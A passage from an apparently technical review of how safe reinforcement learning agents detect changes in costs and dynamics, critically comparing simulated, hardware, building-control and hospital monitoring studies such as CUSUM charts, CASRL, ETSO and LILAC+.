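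They also measured how many alarms were correct and how many changes each method found. The rivals are NP-CDM, which monitors the sequence of states, and the two-threshold rule that Banerjee and colleagues proposed. An alarm counts as correct if it lies within a set number of samples of the true change, on either side. Each cell gives the share of correct alarms, then the share of changes found:

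| Method | 5 states, within 100 samples | 5 states, within 50 samples | 12 states, within 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context Q-learning | 100%, 75% | 100%, 75% | 100%, 100% |
| NP-CDM | 82%, 82% | 40%, 12% | 72%, 63% |
| Two-threshold rule | 71%, 80% | 53%, 62% | 0%, 0% |

The comparison favours Context Q-learning because the other methods used thresholds chosen for five states, and Padakandla and colleagues did not choose new ones for twelve states. With a lower threshold, NP-CDM reached 81% and 76% within 50 samples. The results come from only 20 runs. If Context Q-learning raised 15 alarms and all were correct, the true share of false alarms could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence.

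The records leave out the action, which is a problem for an agent that is still learning. If the robot learns to go around wet floors instead of crossing them, the distribution of its records changes even though the environment has not. A version for safety costs would need to record the state, the action and the cost.

Padakandla and colleagues also simulated a road junction with four incoming lanes. The agent set the length of each green light, and the traffic volume changed halfway through a million simulated seconds. The agent tried to minimise a cost equal to the total length of the queues, which was not a safety limit. The long-run cost was about 1,100 with Context Q-learning and 1,400 with ordinary Q-learning. Padakandla and colleagues don't report when the method detected the change in this experiment.

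### How the policy affects the delay

Actions that reveal more about the environment can shorten the delay, as the earlier section on probing explained. Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, measured this effect for an agent that has no model. The agent orders stock for a warehouse with room for five units, and the average daily demand changes on day 1,000. The detector is a CUSUM on daily income:

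W = max(0, W + R − μ₀ − ησ₀)

where R is the day's income, μ₀ and σ₀ are its old mean and standard deviation, and η is the change that the designer is willing to tolerate. A mirrored version detects a drop.

Chen and colleagues compared the agent's learned ordering policy with one that keeps the warehouse full, which reveals the most about demand, as in the earlier shop example. They tried two values of η for each change, and the table gives the shorter mean delay for each policy, in days:

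| Average daily demand, before and after | Full warehouse | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 4, then 1.8 | 26 | 53 |
| 3, then 1 | 18 | 22 |
| 3.5, then 2.5 | 89 | 160 |
| 2, then 4 | 19 | 100 |
| 1.5, then 3.5 | 12 | 35 |
| 2, then 3 | 50 | 225 |

The false alarm rate was between 0.7% and 1.0% in every case. A full warehouse helps most when demand rises, because a poorly stocked one then runs out. Chen and colleagues also tested a two-threshold rule like that of Banerjee and colleagues, which fills the warehouse only while the evidence is between the thresholds. This rule detected the change sooner and earned more overall than a rule that never probed. Their averages exclude runs with a false alarm, so they leave out the cost of reacting to one.

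The choice of η can matter more than the choice of policy. When demand dropped from 4 to 1.8, lowering η from 0.92 to 0.7 cut the learned policy's detection delay from 228 days to 53 without causing more false alarms. Keeping the warehouse full with η still at 0.92 cut the delay only to 96 days.

Prices and storage charges stayed the same throughout these experiments. Income changed only because customers bought more or less, so an alarm on the reward signal did not mean that the reward function had changed. The detector also estimates μ₀ and σ₀ from 100 days of income. That many observations would be far too few to estimate them for a rare harm, such as the robot's falls, which happen about once in 100 dry crossings.

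### When the experimenter knows the change time

A simulation can measure false alarm rates that would take years to measure in a building. To estimate a rate of one in 10,000 crossings to within about 20%, the operator needs around 100 false alarms, or a million crossings with no change. Simulating that many crossings takes only modest computing, but a field trial of that size would be impossible. However, no simulation could confirm a rate of 10⁻⁴³, and that figure depends entirely on the model being right.

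In a simulator, the true cost function is also available. An experimenter could change only the costs, only the dynamics, only the rewards or only the policy, and count how often a cost alarm follows each change. This would directly measure how often other changes trigger false cost alarms. The four scenarios of the Q-function test come closest to this experiment, but they involve no costs, and the test has only one kind of alarm.

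Testers who know how the simulated environment will change can also easily choose settings that an operator could not have chosen. In the warehouse, for example, the best η depended on how much demand was about to change. A simulator also contains only the causes that its designer thought of. If it doesn't include soapy floors, the tests can't reveal that a detector mistakes them for a changed hazard.

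Simulations of this kind are a poor guide to what share of alarms would be real in practice, because almost every run contains a change. In the warehouse experiment, monitoring began about 400 days before the change. If 1% of runs had a false alarm in that time, the detector would raise about one false alarm every 40,000 days, and nearly every alarm in the experiment would be correct. If real changes came only once every 400,000 days, ten out of eleven alarms from the same detector would be false.

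## Simulated tests of safe agents that infer their context

Some safe agents keep a probability for every context they might be in and become more cautious as the more dangerous contexts become more probable. They work without alarms, which don't specify what an agent should do next.

### Updating the probability of each context

Suppose the agent has a list of possible contexts, and b(k) is its current probability for context k. It takes action a in state s and observes the next state s′, the reward r and the cost y. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability:

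b_new(k) ∝ P(s′ | s, a, k) × P(r | s, a, k) × P(y | s, a, k) × Σ b(j) q(j, k)

The sum runs over all contexts j, and q(j, k) is the probability of a switch from j to k between two steps. The symbol ∝ means the agent rescales the results so they add up to 1. Multiplying the three likelihoods assumes that the next state, reward and cost are independent given s, a and k. This assumption fails if "fallen" is a state, and the agent then needs the joint probability of all three.

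The policy doesn't appear in the formula. The agent chooses actions based on what it has observed, so the probability of its choice is the same in every context and cancels out. So if the robot learns a route with more wet floors, its choice of route is not evidence of a new context.

With only two contexts, such as the old polish (a wet-floor hazard of 4%) and the slick polish (6.4%), the update works much like Shiryaev's rule, except that the environment can also switch back. Suppose the cleaners switch polishes about once in 1,000 wet crossings.

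The switch term has much the same effect as CUSUM's reset. It keeps the probability of the slick polish at or above 0.1% before each new observation, so the agent never needs more than ln 999 = 6.9 units of evidence to reach even odds. After a switch to the slick polish, gathering that evidence takes at most about 1,100 wet crossings on average. Without the switch term, a late change would take far longer to detect, as with the betting test that never resets.

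### When the result identifies a changed cost

The agent finds the probability that the cost function has changed by adding up the probabilities of all contexts with a new cost function. This estimate is reliable only if the agent's list of contexts includes some that differ only in their costs and some that differ only in their dynamics.

Suppose the list has two contexts: in the first, half the corridors are wet and the polish is old, and in the second, 90% are wet and the polish is slick. On a rainy morning the robot crosses ten corridors, nine of them wet, without falling. Each wet corridor multiplies the odds of the second context by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and crossing it safely multiplies them by a further 0.975. The dry corridor multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the odds start even, they end at about 32 to 1, a 97% probability of slick polish. The robot would therefore tighten its constraint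 on wet floors, even though it had crossed all nine wet corridors safely.

With four contexts, one for each combination of weather and polish, the probability of slick polish falls from 50% to 44% over the same morning.

Many agents have no such list and instead use a neural network to compress recent experience into a latent vector, a short series of numbers that helps predict what comes next. Unless the designer separates them, the same numbers can represent a change in costs, in dynamics or in both, as in the list with two entries. If the network receives only states and actions, the factor P(y | s, a, k) is missing too, so a change in cost that doesn't affect the agent's movements has no effect on the inferred context.

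An agent does not need a separate cost model, however, if the cost is a known function of the state, such as 1 for a collision. The probability that an action leads to harm can then change only through the dynamics, so an agent that infers the dynamics can calculate the new hazard. Most of the experiments below use this kind of cost. They test whether an agent can keep up with a hazard that changes through the dynamics, but not whether it can detect a new cost for the same outcome.

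A successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, separates costs from dynamics by design. It stores M(s, a; s′, a′), the expected number of future visits to each pair (s′, a′) after taking action a in state s, usually with later visits discounted. The expected future cost is then

Σ M(s, a; s′, a′) c(s′, a′)

If a trip averages six wet crossings and four dry ones, the expected number of falls is 6 × 4% + 4 × 1% = 0.28. With the slick polish, it is 0.42. Only c has changed, and M stays valid as long as the policy and the dynamics stay the same. This makes it easy to recalculate a policy's cost, but it doesn't detect the change. An experiment that changes the costs and gives the agent the new c tests replanning. A test of detection would require the agent to estimate c from its own falls.

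### CASRL and the pole-balancing test

*Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents an agent called CASRL that infers its context from movements alone. It predicts the next state with a fixed model, trained beforehand in an undisturbed simulator, and a second model that adds a correction based on everything the agent has seen in the current episode. The second model is an attentive neural process, a network that turns any number of observed transitions into a probability distribution over a latent vector. The agent also gets an estimate of the correction's uncertainty from this distribution.

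To choose an action, CASRL samples many sequences of actions and simulates each one repeatedly. It subtracts a large penalty for every step that seems likely to be unsafe and ranks each sequence by the average of its worst outcomes. Then it takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again. It also penalizes a sequence if the fixed model alone predicts a violation, which protects the agent while the correction is still poor.

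Chen and colleagues tested CASRL on two tasks:

- **Cart-pole:** a cart swings up a pole while keeping its angle between −10° and 225°. The pole's length and the masses of the pole and cart change at the start of each episode.
- **Feeding robot:** an arm brings medicine to a patient's mouth without touching the patient. The head moves forward and turns at speeds that change from one episode to the next.

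CASRL had fewer violations and earned more reward than a method that retrains its network during the episode, but Chen and colleagues show the violation rates only in graphs. Adding a requirement of safety under the fixed model reduced violations considerably, with little loss of reward.

The dynamics changed in both tasks, and the agent knew in advance which states were safe. It had to infer the new dynamics but not when they changed, because they changed only between episodes and it started each episode with an empty record. Unlike the formula above, CASRL has no cost likelihood or switch term.

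The feeding robot's violation rate jumped early in training because the arm had to learn to reach the patient before it could touch them, not because the environment had become more dangerous.

### Identifying a context with a guarantee

CASRL has no guarantee that it infers the right context. Baumann and Schön (2024), in *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts*, provide one for a list of separate contexts. Their example is a Furuta pendulum, a rotating arm that balances a pole. Someone may have put a weight on the tip of the pole, and the agent has to improve its controller without dropping the pole. Before each experiment, it works out the context as follows:

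1. It estimates the probability of each context from a cheap measurement, such as a photograph of the weight, and calculates an error margin. If the lower bound for one context exceeds a threshold, the agent accepts that context.
2. Otherwise, it runs a test with a controller assumed safe in every context. It makes the pendulum move with a signal of varying frequency and records the motion.
3. It compares the recording with earlier ones from each known context. If none is close enough, it adds a new context to the list.

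The comparison uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If a kernel measures the similarity of two observations on a scale from 0 to 1, then

MMD² = average similarity within the new recording + average similarity within the old one − 2 × average similarity between them

With unlimited independent data, this is zero only if both recordings come from the same distribution. With limited data, no test can guarantee to detect an arbitrarily small difference. Baumann and Schön therefore build a minimum difference into their definition of a context. For r roughly independent samples and an error probability δ, two contexts must differ by more than

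4√(2/r) × (1 + √(2 ln(2/δ)))

Baumann and Schön keep only every 50th sample to reduce the dependence between samples, which leaves 50 from a run of 2,500. With δ at 5%, the formula then requires a difference of about 3.0, but MMD² can never exceed 2, so the guarantee would cover no pair of contexts. Baumann and Schön calculate that a guarantee of distinguishing one of their weights from no weight would take about 350,000 samples. On the real pendulum, however, every test identified the right weight and the pole never fell.

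In simulation, the pole's mass and length changed, and the agent received a noisy reading of the weight's height. Over 1,000 rounds, an agent that ignored the context dropped the pole 55 times, while the agent that identified the context never dropped it. Testing before every experiment also prevented all failures but doubled the total time. The height reading made some of those tests unnecessary.

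The theorem's guarantee is much weaker than this record. If the agent accepts a context at 80% confidence and each of the three other error probabilities is 5%, an experiment is safe with probability at least 0.8 × 0.95³ = 69%.

A harder simulation had five contexts, with heights of 1, 2, 2.5, 2.75 and 2.875 and measurement noise of 0.1. The agent mainly confused the two closest contexts. Raising the acceptance threshold reduced errors but required more tests.

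The agent had to identify each context itself, although it could assume that a new one would begin only between experiments. The changes were in the dynamics, and a context is defined entirely by motion, so two floors on which the robot moves identically would count as one context even if a fall did more damage on one of them.

A designer could compare records of falls instead. With a kernel that only checks whether two outcomes match, the published formula requires over 300 million wet crossings to guarantee distinguishing a 4% hazard from a 6.4% one, because the guarantee assumes so little about the data. The CUSUM discussed earlier needs about 490, but it relies on a model of the hazard and offers a different guarantee.

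### A safety monitor that doesn't need the context

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022) protects an agent from its own errors about context. The agent manages requests to a group of simulated servers. If a server responds too slowly, the agent can send a copy of the request to another one, which can shorten the wait but adds to the load. Every half second, the agent chooses how long to wait before sending copies, or chooses to send none. Its reward is higher when the slowest 5% of responses are faster.

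The system has three parts besides the learner:

- An **environment detector** uses the rate and size of incoming jobs to classify the workload. Each type of workload has its own policy, and the agent explores only when a type is new.
- A **safety monitor** takes control when any queue has more than 50 jobs and gives it back once every queue has fewer than 3.
- A **default policy**, which sends no copies, runs while the safety monitor is in control.

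Like the separate thresholds for tightening and relaxing discussed earlier, the two limits keep control from switching back and forth when the queue hovers around 50. The monitor also works when the detector is wrong, because a long queue is a problem whatever caused it. Without this protection, response times during learning could grow without limit.

Hamadanian and colleagues used workloads from one day of a large web company's operations. The agent had to classify each workload itself, and a 10% error rate in the detector did not worsen the results. An error here only selects a less suitable policy and doesn't change the safety limits, so the result is weak evidence about errors that would relax a constraint.

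On a workload that changed gradually over the day, the full system did 22% better on average than a single policy. With its default settings, MBCD, the CUSUM-based method from the previous section, created hundreds of models. Even after tuning, it could not separate the workloads because they changed too gradually in one trace and too often in another. The comparison favours the simpler detector because Hamadanian and colleagues fitted its categories to the same traces.

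They also tested the approach on video streaming, where viewers' network connections changed. Separate policies for five groups of viewers did about as well as policies chosen with perfect knowledge of the group.

The workload affects the dynamics, while the reward function and the queue limits stay the same. The detector uses only data on the incoming jobs, so it can't detect a changed cost function. If new servers started to fail at 30 waiting jobs, the monitor would still not trigger until a queue passed 50.

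### Constraints that adapt to traffic

Four 2026 papers by Tomashevskiy change the constraint itself when traffic changes. All use simulated driving, mostly a car that has to merge onto a highway. In the paper that presents LILAC+, Tomashevskiy describes a context by the density of traffic, the aggressiveness of other drivers and the noise in the sensors. LILAC+ forecasts the next contexts from how often each has followed another, and it adapts the constraint in three ways:

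- Denser or more aggressive traffic requires larger gaps and more time before a possible collision.
- If the forecast context is changing faster than the agent has safely adapted in the past, all these limits become stricter.
- The agent divides its remaining safety budget by the number of remaining steps. Forecast risk reduces the result further.

Suppose the delivery robot is allowed three falls in 100 crossings, so its limit starts at 3% per crossing. If it falls twice in the first 50 crossings, it has one fall left for the other 50, and the limit drops to 2%.

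The results are averages over 30 runs with strong changes in traffic:

| Agent | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints achieved 98% of the total improvement. Adapting the constraints removed two-thirds of the remaining violations but reduced the reward by another 8%.

The detector read the current context directly from the simulator, so it did not have to infer it from traffic. It also used recent safety events, but the experiment doesn't measure how well it would work without being given the context. The paper's definition of a context allows the cost function to change, but the experiment varied traffic and sensor noise instead. The designer chose the limits for each context in advance, and the agent did not learn from collisions that an action had become more dangerous.

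*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a driving agent that infers its context. At the start of each episode, one network summarises a short series of states, actions and next states in a latent vector. A second network forecasts the vector for at least ten episodes ahead. A third makes a cautious prediction of the car's clearance, which is the distance to the nearest vehicle minus a safe distance that increases with speed.

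The forecast also has an error margin. A method called conformal calibration uses earlier forecast errors to choose a region of contexts large enough to contain most of the true ones. The agent then accepts only actions that look safe throughout this region. When the context changed after 30% of episodes on average, the collision rates were:

| Agent | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| No safety layer | 17.52% |
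| Fixed constraint | 6.72% |
| Constraint adapted to the inferred context | 2.74% |
| With forecasts, but no calibration | 2.03% |
| Full method | 0.21% |

Inferring the context more than halved the collision rate compared with a fixed constraint. Forecasting added little by itself, while calibration cut the rate by a factor of ten. This suggests that much of the benefit came from allowing for errors in the context, not from knowing it more accurately. The exact size of the reduction is uncertain because a summary table gives a collision rate of 1.88% for the full method on the same road, but the separate results for that road are all 0.95% or lower.

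The agent in this experiment had to infer each context, but the context again changed only between episodes. The formula for a safe distance stayed fixed, and the network received no costs. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the experiments don't isolate which part of the context changes.

The agent in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* also infers its context from movements. It compares two distances between latent vectors:

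ρ = forecast change in context / largest change from which the agent usually recovers safely

The denominator of ρ comes from training runs. When ρ exceeds 1, the agent tightens its risk threshold and replaces actions whose risk exceeds it. A large change in traffic would therefore make the agent more cautious even if the new traffic were safer.

Tomashevskiy reports fewer violations shortly after changes of context, which the paper describes as changes in the dynamics. The experiment switched contexts with a probability of 50% at every step, so a context lasted two steps on average. This is a hard test of adaptation, but contexts changed far more often than they would in a building where a polish stays in use for weeks.

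*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) uses a runtime shield instead of inferring a hidden context. The shield checks each action just before a simulated car takes it and replaces any action whose cost exceeds a limit. The limit is the remaining safety budget divided by the remaining steps, and dense or rapidly changing traffic lowers it. Across four kinds of road, the average collision rate dropped from 8.2% to 0.7%. The only comparison was with an unshielded agent, so the experiment doesn't show how much a fixed shield would have reduced collisions.

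The shield uses one cost function in all traffic. It guarantees that every action stays within the limit only if that function is right and a safe alternative is available. If the robot used such a shield and the wet-floor hazard rose unnoticed, extra falls would use up the budget faster and lower the limit for every action. The robot would become more careful everywhere without identifying the wet floors as the cause.

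Tomashevskiy describes an earlier survey, also by Tomashevskiy, as sorting methods for safe learning in changing environments by how they write the constraint, how they enforce it, and whether they adapt reactively, quickly or proactively. For detection, it matters more whether a method infers its current context or is given it. LILAC+ counts as proactive because it forecasts the next context, but the simulator supplies the current one.

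### When the agent knows that the task has changed

Coursey and colleagues state that they announce each change, and their experiments show that the problem remains hard even then. They wanted agents that stay safe in a new task without forgetting earlier ones. Their main method, Safe EWC, subtracts five times the cost from the reward. After each task, it also estimates which network weights were important and penalises later changes to them. This requires knowing when a task ends.

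The table compares it with an ordinary learner, a learner that protects old weights but ignores costs, and CPO, the algorithm from *Constrained Policy Optimization*. The cheetah and the ant lose and regain limbs, while the robot arm must avoid tipping a coffee mug. Costs are average totals per task over five runs:

| Method | Cheetah's cost | Ant's cost | Arm's cost | Arm's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
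| Ordinary learner | 7,368 | 9,181 | 112,210 | 89% |
| Protects old weights | 6,423 | 11,062 | 130,253 | 88% |
| CPO | 496 | 886 | 68,818 | 85% |
| Safe EWC | 393 | 312 | 25,014 | 14% |

Safe EWC had the lowest cost of the four in every environment, but it rarely completed its task when the mug was on the table. Coursey and colleagues also tried protecting mainly the weights associated with low costs. This hardly reduced violations, so preserving the agent's behavior from safe moments was not enough to keep it safe.

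A low cost can also be a sign of poor performance. In the cheetah task, the agent incurs a cost only for running too fast. A method that replays old experience had not learned to run well, so its cost was 667, less than a tenth of the ordinary learner's, but its reward was about a quarter of the ordinary learner's.

Costs often jumped when a new task began, although the cost function had not changed. When the robot arm moved on from closing a faucet to pushing a button, CPO tipped the mug more, and it did so again when the button task returned. A detector monitoring total cost could have falsely reported a change in the cost function both times.

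Coursey and colleagues leave open how imperfect detection would affect their results. They expect smaller changes to require less adaptation but to be harder to detect. A small change can still matter for safety, as with the slick polish, which hardly affects how the robot moves but can push the fall rate over the limit.

### Changing the cost without telling the agent

Good safety scores when an agent is given its context don't show that it can detect a changed cost. Suppose two robots would follow the same constraint once they knew about the slick polish, but the operator tells one at once and the other relies on the CUSUM. The first has no extra falls from delay, while the second has about twelve for every change. An experiment that announces the change to both robots would give them the same score.

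The cheetah benchmark would suit the test suggested in the previous section, which changes one thing at a time. In one run, an experimenter could lower the speed limit from 3.2 to 2.5 metres per second without announcing it. In another, the cheetah would lose a leg while the speed limit stayed the same. A good cost detector should raise an alarm only in the first run, even if the injured cheetah breaks the limit more often.

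A lower speed limit would be easy to detect. A cheetah that usually runs at 3 metres per second would start to incur costs immediately, and because the cost signal has no noise, a single step would reveal the change. If the experimenter raised the limit to 4 metres per second, a cheetah that always obeyed the old limit would never detect the change.

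## Evidence from hardware, buildings and hospitals

Missed changes do no harm in simulation, but a real machine may crash on the first run after one, so physical tests of change detection are short and rarely include enough changes to measure error rates. Hospitals have much longer records of harm, but they monitor surgeons and wards rather than learning agents.

### An alarm that resets what counts as safe

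*Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2023) tested a change detector on small quadcopters. Four numbers, called gains, determine how strongly a quadcopter corrects errors in its position. The learner can try new gains on each flight, and it gets a higher score the closer the quadcopter keeps to a series of waypoints. Bad gains can make the quadcopter crash.

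Their algorithm, Event-Triggered SafeOpt (ETSO), models the score with a Gaussian process, as TVSafeOpt does for its safety function. For any gains θ, the process predicts a mean score μ(θ) and a standard deviation σ(θ), which is small near gains that the quadcopter has already flown. The learner may use θ only if

μ(θ) − 2σ(θ) ≥ limit

Among the permitted gains, the learner picks the most uncertain of those that might be the best or might extend the permitted set. After a fixed number of flights, it stops exploring and keeps the gains with the best predicted score.

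This much is ordinary SafeOpt, which assumes that the same gains always earn the same score apart from noise. ETSO checks the assumption after every flight and raises an alarm if

|score − μ(θ)| > k × (¾ σ(θ) + ¼ σₙ)

where σₙ is the standard deviation of the noise, and k grows slowly with the number of flights since the last reset. After an alarm, ETSO takes these steps:

1. It flies once with a backup controller, which uses the default gains from the quadcopter's firmware.
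2. It deletes all its data except this flight and the one that caused the alarm.
3. It sets a new limit, based on the backup controller's new score.
4. It starts exploring again from the backup gains.

The trigger compares each score with the one predicted for the gains in use, so trying worse gains does not cause an alarm as long as the model predicts their scores well. The test conditions on the agent's choice of gains, much as the risk-adjusted CUSUM does.

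The paper gives the third step too little attention. With the published settings, the limit is roughly 23% below the backup controller's score. If a change makes the backup controller stray twice as far from the waypoints, the limit allows every other controller about twice the deviation as well. Under the same rule, the delivery robot's limit on falls would double if the backup route became twice as dangerous. That may be sensible when no controller can do better than the backup, but it relaxes the constraint because conditions have got worse.

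The fractions in the trigger also void its guarantee against false alarms. Without them, the threshold is k × (σ + σₙ), and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most a chosen δ, provided that the score follows the model. Holzapfel and colleagues lowered the threshold because k keeps growing and the trigger would otherwise miss later changes. Suppose δ is 5%, k grows at a commonly used rate, and the quadcopter has flown nine times with its final gains after nine flights of exploration. The original threshold is then about 6.0 σₙ. The lowered one is about 2.2 σₙ, which detects smaller changes, but noise alone would exceed it on about 3% of flights.

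### What happened to the quadcopters

Holzapfel and colleagues compared ETSO with two versions of SafeOpt. One stopped exploring after the same number of flights as ETSO, and the other never stopped. In simulation, each run had 60 flights, with a change at flight 30. Battery life limited the real runs to 16 or 20 flights.

Two of the changes affected only the task. When the path changed from a flat figure eight to a flat hourglass, the scores hardly changed and ETSO did not reset, which avoided needless exploration. When the new path included changes in altitude, ETSO reset and then found better gains than either version of SafeOpt in simulation.

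The third change weakened the controller that keeps the quadcopter level, which has the same effect as giving the controller a wrong value for the quadcopter's moment of inertia. In simulation, the controller's strength dropped to 65%, and the version of SafeOpt that never stopped exploring crashed in all 50 runs. It still treated gains as safe if they had been safe before the change. Neither ETSO nor the other version of SafeOpt crashed.

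On the real quadcopter, the strength dropped to 40%. Each version of SafeOpt crashed in two of ten runs, while ETSO never crashed. Even the version that had stopped exploring was no longer safe. Holzapfel and colleagues attribute this to one flight influencing the next, despite the pauses they had added between flights.

The hardware result is encouraging but statistically weak. If ETSO and one version of SafeOpt were equally likely to crash, both of the two crashes in their 20 runs would be SafeOpt's 24% of the time. ETSO's ten runs without a crash are also compatible with a true crash rate of up to 26% per run, at 95% confidence. Holzapfel and colleagues show ETSO's resets only in a graph and give no figures for false alarms or detection delay.

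### What the safety proof assumes

Holzapfel and colleagues prove that ETSO stays safe when conditions change. Their proof relies on SafeOpt's existing guarantee, which applies between changes. When a change occurs, ETSO detects it and returns to the backup controller, after which the guarantee applies again.

The second step assumes that ETSO detects every change that matters for performance, and that the gains in use when a change occurs do not cause a crash under the new conditions before the alarm. The theorem therefore assumes the two things a designer would most want a detector to establish. The backup controller must also be safe in all conditions, and changes must be some minimum time apart.

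The first assumption is hardest to meet during exploration, when the learner picks uncertain gains and only a large gap between predicted and observed scores raises an alarm. For example, suppose δ is again 5% on the fifth flight after a reset, and scores are rescaled so that the backup controller scores −1 and the limit is −1.23. Gains with a predicted score of −0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.16 are permitted because their lower bound is −1.22. But ETSO raises an alarm only if the score drops below about −1.38, so a flight could score −1.3, worse than the limit, without an alarm. The model would learn something from that flight, but it would combine the new score with scores from before the change.

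The second assumption held for ETSO in the experiments, but whether it holds depends on the size of the change. For example, a quadcopter that loses a rotor will not complete the flight that would have triggered the alarm. For such systems, Holzapfel and colleagues suggest adding a method that intervenes during a flight to prevent a crash.

ETSO also uses one score for both performance and safety, so an alarm doesn't show which of them changed. ETSO responded in the same way when a change in altitude made the task harder and when a weakened controller changed the dynamics. The score covers a whole flight, so it is closer to the expected cost of a policy than to the per-step cost c(s, a). To test for a changed cost function, a designer would need a separate safety signal, such as the distance to the nearest wall, with its own model and trigger.

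Even then, as with MBCD, detection would not be as fast for rare harm, because a quadcopter's score is a continuous measurement with little noise.

### A building that lent its data

Heating and cooling control is a natural place to look for longer field tests of reinforcement learning, because a bad decision usually causes discomfort rather than injury. But the literature review *Reinforcement learning for HVAC control in intelligent buildings* found real deployments in only 23% of the studies it covered.

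Naug, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas (2020), in *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for control of Smart Buildings*, worked with a three-storey university building with offices, classrooms and a gymnasium. Their agent sets the temperature of the air that the ventilation system releases, and can change it by at most 2°F every half hour. The reward combines energy savings with a measure of comfort.

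Naug and colleagues used 20 months of sensor data from the building, but their agent never controlled it in this study. They trained neural networks on the data to predict the building's energy use at each setting, and used those predictions to train and score the agent. Each week, they updated the networks and the policy with the latest data, then tested the policy on the following week. They also describe a version that relearns when the reward declines, but the experiment followed the weekly schedule and had no alarms.

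Over 31 weeks, they compared the relearning agent and an agent that never relearned with the building's existing rules:

| Energy use compared with the existing rules | Relearning agent | Fixed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | −12.6% | −12.8% |
| Heating | −7.2% | +54.9% |

The fixed agent had last trained in warm weather. When the weather turned cold in October, the agent kept releasing cool air, and the rooms' own units had to heat it. This is a clear example of an outdated policy, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The networks' typical error for a half-hour was up to 30% in most weeks, several times the heating saving. These errors may partly cancel over a week, but a consistent bias would not.

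A later version does use a detector. In *An End-to-End Relearning Framework for Building Energy Optimization*, Naug, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) fit a straight line to the agent's recent rewards, over windows of two to six hours. The agent relearns if the line slopes downwards, explains more than 65% of the variance and has a p-value below 0.05. They tested this on a simulated five-zone building over a year of Nashville weather. The agent generally used less energy than the rule-based controller and two standard learning algorithms, and it adapted in 60% to 80% less time than those two algorithms.

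It also relearned between 8 and 16 times a week, or at least 416 times a year. Naug and colleagues list only 75 detected changes, and they don't report a false alarm rate. They suggest that the agent relearns so often because it retains too little of what it learned before. The test itself may also contribute, because energy use often rises for several hours in the morning, which would give the reward a steady downward trend on a day when nothing has changed.

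As with ETSO, the monitor uses a single signal. A cold spell changes the dynamics, while an occupant who picks a new temperature changes the comfort part of the reward, and both can lower the total reward. Relearning after a false alarm mostly wastes computing time here. It would be more serious if each of those 416 alarms also led to a change in a safety constraint.

Naug (2022) reports in *Deep learning methods applied to modeling and policy optimization in large buildings* that the approach and its reward monitor also ran in a real campus building. The savings and relearning counts above come from the two model-based tests, so they do not show how often the monitor was right in that building.

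### Surgeons with different patients

Hospitals have used sequential tests to monitor real harm for decades. Whether a patient dies within 30 days is a binary outcome, like whether a robot falls. The cardiac surgery data used in Wittenberg's study cover 6,994 operations by seven surgeons at one British hospital between 1992 and 1998.

A few of Wittenberg's results, discussed earlier, show that the risk-adjusted CUSUM's false alarm rate depends on the patients. The full study calculates that rate for 102,771 patient mixes, which are mathematical distributions of risk scores rather than groups of real patients. A model based on the hospital's data converts each score into a probability of death. All the mixes use the same chart, which averages 7,500 operations before a false alarm for the original patients.

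The false alarm rate depends almost entirely on the average risk score. It is nearly the same for two mixes of cases with the same average, even if one has many moderate cases and the other has a few extreme ones. An operator could therefore monitor the average predicted hazard of an agent's actions instead of the whole visitation distribution.

In the real records, the differences between surgeons were much larger than the differences between years. The chart would average between about 6,100 and 10,800 operations before a false alarm with the patient mixes of individual surgeons, compared with about 6,700 to 8,000 with the mixes of individual years from 1994 to 1998. Charts designed to detect small changes are more sensitive to the patient mix than charts designed to detect large ones.

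Wittenberg also calculated detection delays after setting a separate threshold for each mix, so that every chart averages 7,500 operations before a false alarm. Detecting a doubling of the odds of death takes an average of 142 operations for a very high-risk mix and 296 for a very low-risk one. Detecting a halving takes between 224 and 601.

These delays are long in calendar time. The surgeon with the riskiest patients performed 287 operations in the first two years. At that rate, the chart would take 179 operations, or about 15 months, to detect doubled odds. For the surgeon with the safest patients, detection would take about 21 months. Either surgeon would work for about 50 years, on average, before a false alarm, so a hospital could reasonably accept more false alarms in return for a shorter delay.

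The calculated false alarm rate of even a well-known chart can be wrong. Steiner and colleagues, who developed the method, calculated that their original chart would run for an average of about 9,600 operations before a false alarm. With a finer numerical approximation, Wittenberg gets 7,388. The chart had therefore been raising false alarms 30% more often than its designers thought, though the patients had not changed.

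### Hospitals in Bavaria

*Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) applied CUSUM charts to many hospitals at once. German regulators compare each hospital's yearly average with a national target, and up to a year and a half can pass between a harmful event and any intervention. A chart updated after every patient could shorten that delay.

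To set each threshold, Hubig and colleagues simulated 100,000 sequences of outcomes for a hospital whose performance had not changed, each with as many outcomes as the hospital has patients in a year. They recorded the CUSUM's highest value in each sequence and set the threshold so that only 5% of these values exceeded it. The false alarm rate is therefore 5% per chart per year, which is easier for a clinician to interpret than an average of 7,500 operations.

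They then ran the charts on records from 2017. Each chart was designed to detect a doubling of the odds:

| Event | Hospitals | Hospitals with an alarm | Alarms expected by chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of over 24 hours before surgery for a broken hip | 163 | 23 | 8 |
| Surgery for a severe bowel disease in premature infants | 34 | 5 | 2 |
| Severe stroke or death after surgery on the carotid artery | 64 | 6 | 3 |

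Alarms were raised by 34 of the 261 charts, compared with about 13 expected by chance, so some of them probably reflect real differences between hospitals. We don't know which ones, because Hubig and colleagues applied the charts to past data and don't report investigating the alarms.

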